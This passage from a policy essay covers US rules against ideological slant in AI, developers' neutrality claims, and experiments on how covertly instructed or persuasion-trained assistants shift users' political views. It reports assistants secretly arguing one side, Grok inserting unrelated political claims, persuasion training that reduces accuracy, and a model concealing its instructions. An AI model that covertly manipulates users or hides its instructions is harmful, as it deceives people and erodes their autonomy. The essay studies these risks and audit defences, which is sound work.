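On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

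That December, the budget office explained how to apply the order. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies to put the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, existing ones. Vendors must supply basic documentation and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, bias test results, and any changes a vendor has made to comply with another government's rules. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. Military and intelligence systems are largely exempt. The guidance has been in force since 11 March 2026 and expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert.

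Supporters present the OMB guidance as a way to make AI more trustworthy. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* emphasises that vendors will have to measure and disclose political bias. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, proposed a policy that would apply to far more than government purchases. The FTC (2026) argues that a company may be deceiving customers if it distorts a model's answers to serve ideological aims it hasn't disclosed. Its example is a developer that secretly alters answers to factual questions to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but probably only if the disclosure was prominent enough to change what people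 expected, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

The FTC also suggested that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers could break the law (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*). Critics saw this as the government itself steering chatbots' answers. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. A commentary in Tech Policy Press describes the proposal as a threat to sue companies whose models express liberal views. Calvert notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, whereas the Oversight Board had data.

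The order's text forbids hidden steering and does not name a doctrine that models must uphold, so it differs in kind from Article 4. Companies can also refuse its terms by giving up federal business, while a Chinese company can't lawfully launch a public chatbot of the kind Article 17 covers without filing. But the critics have a point about who decides, because officials judge which answers are distorted and the order's title names one side's ideology as the problem. A company unsure what officials will object to may lean toward the administration's views to be safe, much as a Chinese platform may promote more than its regulator would have asked for. It is not known whether any company has done so. Finding out would require testing the same model's answers before and after the rules.

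### What developers promise

AI companies also set their own standards. According to Osmonbekov, Anthropic reports a score of 94% for political "even-handedness" on its own test. Claude models showed some of the largest gaps in the audits, but the two results are compatible. A model can treat two American parties alike and still describe the Chinese government more kindly in Chinese than in English, or write a flyer against one head of state and refuse to write one against another. To claim general neutrality, a company would also need to test for these differences.

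Companies have acknowledged mistakes when they became obvious. Waight and colleagues mention xAI, which admitted that a change to its Grok chatbot had steered it toward a particular political topic, and Google, which suspended Gemini's images of people after users found historically inaccurate ones. Users noticed these mistakes because the results were strange, and they would be much less likely to notice a small, consistent slant in answers about one government.

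The Oversight Board found it unclear how AI companies handle national laws that conflict with human rights. It wants the companies to publish their policies on government demands, disclose the requests they receive, and tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer. Social media companies already publish some figures on government requests. When Fortune asked about the Board's findings and the state media study, Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

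A developer's promise of neutrality also covers only part of what users encounter. Other businesses, called operators, build products on the same models and can add their own system prompts, sources and filters. An operator could tell a homework app to credit the army whenever a pupil asks about floods, and the developer's test of the underlying model would not detect it. The American guidance lets agencies ask vendors what they have added to someone else's model. Pupils have no such right, so an auditor would have to test the app itself to find out what it teaches.

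## Whether an instructed AI assistant changes its users' views

Even if an audit shows that an assistant's answers favour a government, those answers may not change users' views. To test this, researchers instruct an assistant to argue one side, then compare its users with people whose assistant had no such instruction. A conversation devoted to one subject often moves people several points on a 100-point scale. However, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that covert persuasion during ordinary use moved people only about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation. None of the experiments below used an assistant that a government had told to promote its values, so they are indirect evidence about such assistants.

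### Writing with a slanted assistant

An assistant can influence people who never ask for its opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue that social media was either good or bad. The assistant affected the opinions in the posts, which 500 independent judges evaluated, and shifted the writers' answers in a survey afterwards.

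Later experiments tested autocomplete, which suggests text as someone types. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reprints the abstract of a 2026 paper on two experiments with 2,582 participants, whose attitudes moved toward the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* gives the shift as about half a point on a five-point scale, even when people did not accept the suggested text. Most participants didn't recognise the bias.

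*Reactive Writers* (2026) helps explain how someone could reject every bad suggestion and still end up closer to the assistant's view. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could evaluate only the ideas the assistant presented. They then adapted the ideas they accepted to their own tone and experience. This resembles selection neglect in a feed. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect.

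### One conversation meant to persuade

Before recent elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Trump supporters moved almost 4 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). These effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements. A summary of the paper reports that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

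Those participants knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). By contrast, in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed American politics with a liberal, conservative or neutral model without knowing which they had. The model's slant could influence their decisions. In the first experiment the topics were unfamiliar, so participants had little prior knowledge to help them resist.

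A model instructed to persuade may change users' views much more than one that is only slanted. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had American voters discuss a policy with a model. Telling the model to argue one side shifted views by more than 10 points compared with conversations without that instruction. When the same models had no such instruction, the researchers detected no effect, and their interval excluded the smallest effect they had declared meaningful in advance. A mild slant picked up from state media in the training data might therefore change few minds in one conversation. But the study covered American policies, and a model's slant on the Chinese government may be much stronger.

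The nearest evidence on Chinese users concerns genetically modified food. Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, had 813 people in China discuss their worries about it with a chatbot built on DeepSeek. Their average attitude toward the food rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale. Everyone talked to the chatbot, so some of the rise may come from answering the same questions twice or guessing what the researchers wanted. The participants were mostly young, and 94% had been to college. Food safety is also a very different subject from patriotism, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether an assistant could instil official values.

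#### Competing with people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders. In text chats about British policies, elite debaters moved people's views 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win bonuses. The AI models moved views 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and raised more money for a charity the canvassers' firm had worked for.

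The researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The AI's remaining effect is hard to dismiss as politeness toward the researchers, because it lasted for months.

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found no such advantage for AI. In two experiments, a chatbot that encouraged more moderate views did about as well as paid human persuaders or a fixed text. According to ZEW, a German economics institute, the chatbot worked from a selected set of fact-checked arguments. That may have removed AI's main advantage in the British experiments, the amount of information it could produce.

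### Claims, training and accuracy

The British debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it doesn't prove that the number of claims mattered most. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims also tended to be more persuasive. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

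Developers can train a model to be more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training for persuasion increased the models' persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and better prompts by as much as 27%. A 51% increase would turn an eight-point shift into one of about 12 points. Making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual mattered less.

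The same methods made the models less accurate. David Rand, an author of both this research and the election experiments, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are no more compelling than truth. A model that has to produce dozens of claims may run out of true ones. Users are bad at detecting the inaccurate ones. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of claims that were inaccurate. A government with a weak case could therefore benefit from an assistant that answers at length, even if it never orders the assistant to lie.

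Tailoring the chatbot to the user helped a little in China. Xi and colleagues gave their chatbot either the user's age and other background details, the user's view of the risks, or both. Only the version with both beat the generic chatbot, by 0.19 points on the seven-point scale, and mainly among people who already saw less risk. An assistant with years of information about a user might do better, but only if it could use that information to make better arguments.

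### Eight weeks of ordinary use

To see what happens outside a staged conversation, Velez and colleagues built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants could import a profile from their usual assistant. They had four weeks to get used to the new one before the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody. The instruction was to do so briefly, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The others used the same assistant without the instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of them to have one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey, which about four-fifths of them answered.

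The hidden instruction moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, with an interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On whether the government should pay every adult about $1,500 a month, the hidden instruction's effect is equivalent to 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation's to 21.

#### Where the effect went

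Part of the gap arose because basic income seldom came up. The average participant with the slanted assistant had about 65 conversations, and about two of them mentioned it. After five weeks, only a third of these participants had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's app, but 40% still never saw one.

The instruction increased the share of people who heard the assigned side of the argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 among the people it reached, which is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Because the instruction reached half the people, its overall effect was a tenth of the open conversation's.

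The weaker effect on people it reached probably has two causes. First, the sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Second, the effect had time to fade. It was 0.10 among people who had discussed a suitable subject within a day of the final survey, though people's own choice of topics determined who was in this group.

An earlier trial on the same platform gives better evidence that such effects fade. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant, which for half of them was instructed to stress social media's benefits for mental health. Compared with a balanced assistant, the instructed one moved views by 0.17 standard deviations while the instruction was running and 0.10 three weeks later. After nine weeks the effect was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero. Regular use could renew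 such an effect, but weekly surveys during the main experiment showed no sign that it was building up. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive arguments as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

Some users also noticed the slant. Users rated the slanted assistant as more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.12 standard deviations each, and were less willing to keep using it. They didn't use it less, but they were paid $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations.

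A determined company may be able to produce a larger effect than the experiment found, because the instruction was restrained, covered a single policy and relied on a prompt instead of training. The effect may also be smaller on most political subjects, because the researchers chose a policy on which few people have firm views and which comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money.

### How an assistant differs from a feed

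| | Ranked feed | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Posts other people have made | An answer written for the user |
| Sources | Many accounts, usually visible | One voice, sometimes with links |
| Leaving | Swipe to the next post | Change the subject or switch assistant |
| Questioning | Comments, which may get no reply | An immediate reply, which may be slanted too |
| Tailoring | Selects posts that suit the user | Can also adapt the argument |
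| Detecting a slant | Compare what users see with a baseline | Compare answers across models, languages and dates |

The first step, turning an order into a change in what the software produces, is simpler for an assistant than for a ranking algorithm, because the developer only has to add a paragraph to the system prompt.

A feed can expose users to a chosen message more easily than an assistant can. A cooking fan who sees an army video between two recipes is not surprised, because feeds jump between subjects, but an assistant that praises the army in the middle of a recipe looks broken. In May 2025 the Grok chatbot began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and people noticed very quickly. In one of the American feed experiments, inserted news made up as much as 15% of what people saw. The slanted assistant brought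 up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations.

An assistant is more likely than a feed to get a user's attention, because someone who asks why a dam failed will probably read the answer, while most posts in a feed get no response. The user can also raise a doubt and get an answer to it, which a video cannot provide. This could protect users if the assistant answers honestly, but an assistant instructed to persuade can use each doubt to choose what to argue against next.

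These differences roughly cancelled out in the field experiment. Its effect was 0.034 standard deviations, at the low end of the 0.03 to 0.12 found by most experiments that changed real feeds. The subjects and periods differ too much to rank the two technologies, but eight weeks with a covertly slanted assistant did not have an unusually large effect.

### Two readings of the evidence

#### Users ask, and trust the answer

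One argument is that assistants are more persuasive than feeds because people come to them for help. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which people saw chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading, and so resisted unwelcome views less. People who ask a question often have no settled answer. An assistant can give them one, support it with more claims than any debater could, and respond to their objections. They will rarely notice which claims are false.

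The field experiment is also limited as evidence against this reading, because its assistant had to find a way to bring up basic income. A government could instead have an assistant slant its answers only when users raise a political subject themselves, so the political content would not seem out of place. The government's instructions could also cover far more than one policy. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Velez and colleagues, 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in a week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about 30 such conversations a year.

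#### Paid talk is unlike ordinary use

The other reading is that the experiments measured conversations that would not otherwise have happened. In the British experiments, people spent a median of 14 minutes discussing a policy because researchers were paying them. In the Claude figures, only 0.51% of conversations concerned elections or voting, and users asked whom to vote for in about one in 10,000. People who do raise politics tend to follow it closely, and they are usually the hardest to persuade.

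The field experiment supports this reading particularly well because the same pool of participants produced both the large effect and the small one, so differences between the people in laboratory and field studies can't explain the gap. Weak models can't explain it either, since both models persuaded people strongly when Velez and colleagues tested them in staged conversations.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* reports that users trust and prefer chatbots that flatter their opinions, so a company that makes its assistant argue with customers also risks losing them. Velez and colleagues scored replies with software that predicts what users like. The briefly slanted replies scored higher than openly persuasive ones two-thirds of the time.

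The second reading has the better evidence on persuasion that users did not ask for. Its evidence is weaker on answers to questions users raise themselves, which the field experiment did not isolate. It also relies partly on users being able to leave, but a Chinese user who switches to another public chatbot gets one governed by the same rules. A better test would let people use an assistant as they like for several months, slant only its answers to political questions they raise, and measure their values as well as their view of one policy.

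### Telling users about the slant

Warning users beforehand can make an AI model less persuasive in conversation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a model instructed to change their views. Some participants first read a warning that such models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the shift in views by about 48% (interval 37% to 59%) and did not significantly lower general trust in AI.

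"About half" may overstate the warning's effect, because the figure depends on the averaging method. The warning reduced the shift by about 2.1 points, and the average shift without a warning was 8.4 points. That looks closer to a quarter, although the two averages weight topics differently. By either estimate, much of the shift remained.

Telling people which side the model would argue had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. A rule requiring companies to disclose that an assistant has persuasive instructions may therefore help users even if they don't study the details. But participants read the warning just before a single conversation, and a notice that appears every day would probably lose some of its effect as people stopped reading it.

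Warnings about bias may reduce a chatbot's influence partly by triggering party loyalty. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. This reduced persuasion by 28%, and the strongest warning led people to write more and argue back more often. The chatbot, however, was being used to correct economic misconceptions and was instructed to be truthful. Without a warning, 34.4% of people completely abandoned their misconception, compared with 22.1% after the strongest warning. A government could use the same tactic to get citizens to ignore a critical foreign assistant.

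Telling people where an assistant comes from seems to affect its persuasiveness much less. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) introduced the same model to 403 Americans as either American or Chinese. Before talking to it, people expected less goodwill and integrity from the "Chinese" model, but it changed their views just as much. Similarly, *Can ChatGPT change your mind?*, published in Tech Policy Press, found little evidence that persuasion depended on people knowing the source was an AI.

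Warnings also failed in the autocomplete experiments, according to Particle.news. A warned user can argue with an assistant in conversation, but a writer may not think of a suggested phrase as an argument. Knowing about AI isn't a dependable defence either. Aldahoul and colleagues found no difference between people who were more and less familiar with language models. Among Chinese participants who were wary of modified food, those with more experience using AI changed their views less, but those who said they knew more about it changed their views more.

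### Audits, alternatives and opposing views

Outsiders can detect some slants without deciding what a neutral answer would be. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method of asking several models the same questions and measuring how far one departs from the others. On 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, DeepSeek-R1 departed consistently from the comparison models, but a copy hosted by Amazon did not. On American politics, neither stood out. The difference between the two copies on the China questions suggests that the slant came from how the service ran the model, not only from what the model had learned. The comparison models were mostly Western, so using Chinese ones might give a different result.

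Auditors who count only refusals will miss answers that adopt the state's framing. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that, over 21,708 tests, 10.9% of answers framed the subject as the Chinese state does, while 4.1% were refusals.

A covert instruction like the one in the field experiment would be harder to find. If an assistant raises the subject of its instruction in 3.4% of ordinary conversations, an auditor needs about 87 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and would then have to realise that it was deliberate. Asking the assistant won't necessarily help, because one of the two models did not reveal its instructions when the researchers asked. Repeating the same questions every week would be more effective, since a new instruction should change the answers. The risk of discovery probably deters a large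 company that could lose its audience, but it deters a government much less if the slant is already official policy.

A choice of assistants helps only if their instructions differ. Users of the slanted assistant became less willing to keep using it, so a company that steers its users could lose them to rivals that don't. In China, the more useful alternative may be another copy of the same model, such as the one on Amazon's servers, for people with the skill and access to use it. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* discusses giving users several chatbot personas with different outlooks. Users would then see disagreement, but a company that controls all the personas can slant them all.

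Some indirect evidence supports showing people opposing views. When Chinese participants watched an emotional clip from each side of the debate over the 2023 draft law, they commented much like people who had seen neither. People also seem fairly willing to hear the other side from a chatbot. ZEW describes a chatbot that reduced polarisation over American support for Ukraine by about 20 percentage points, and part of the effect remained a month later. However, the chatbot was instructed to move everyone toward the middle of the scale, which is also a form of steering.

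If an assistant instructed to defend a government also writes the opposing case, it could present the critics' weakest argument, answer it at length and appear balanced. Users would then judge only the objections it had selected, much as the writers in *Reactive Writers* judged only the ideas their assistant offered. Links to the critics' own writing would be harder to manipulate, but they would help only if the pages were not blocked and users opened them.
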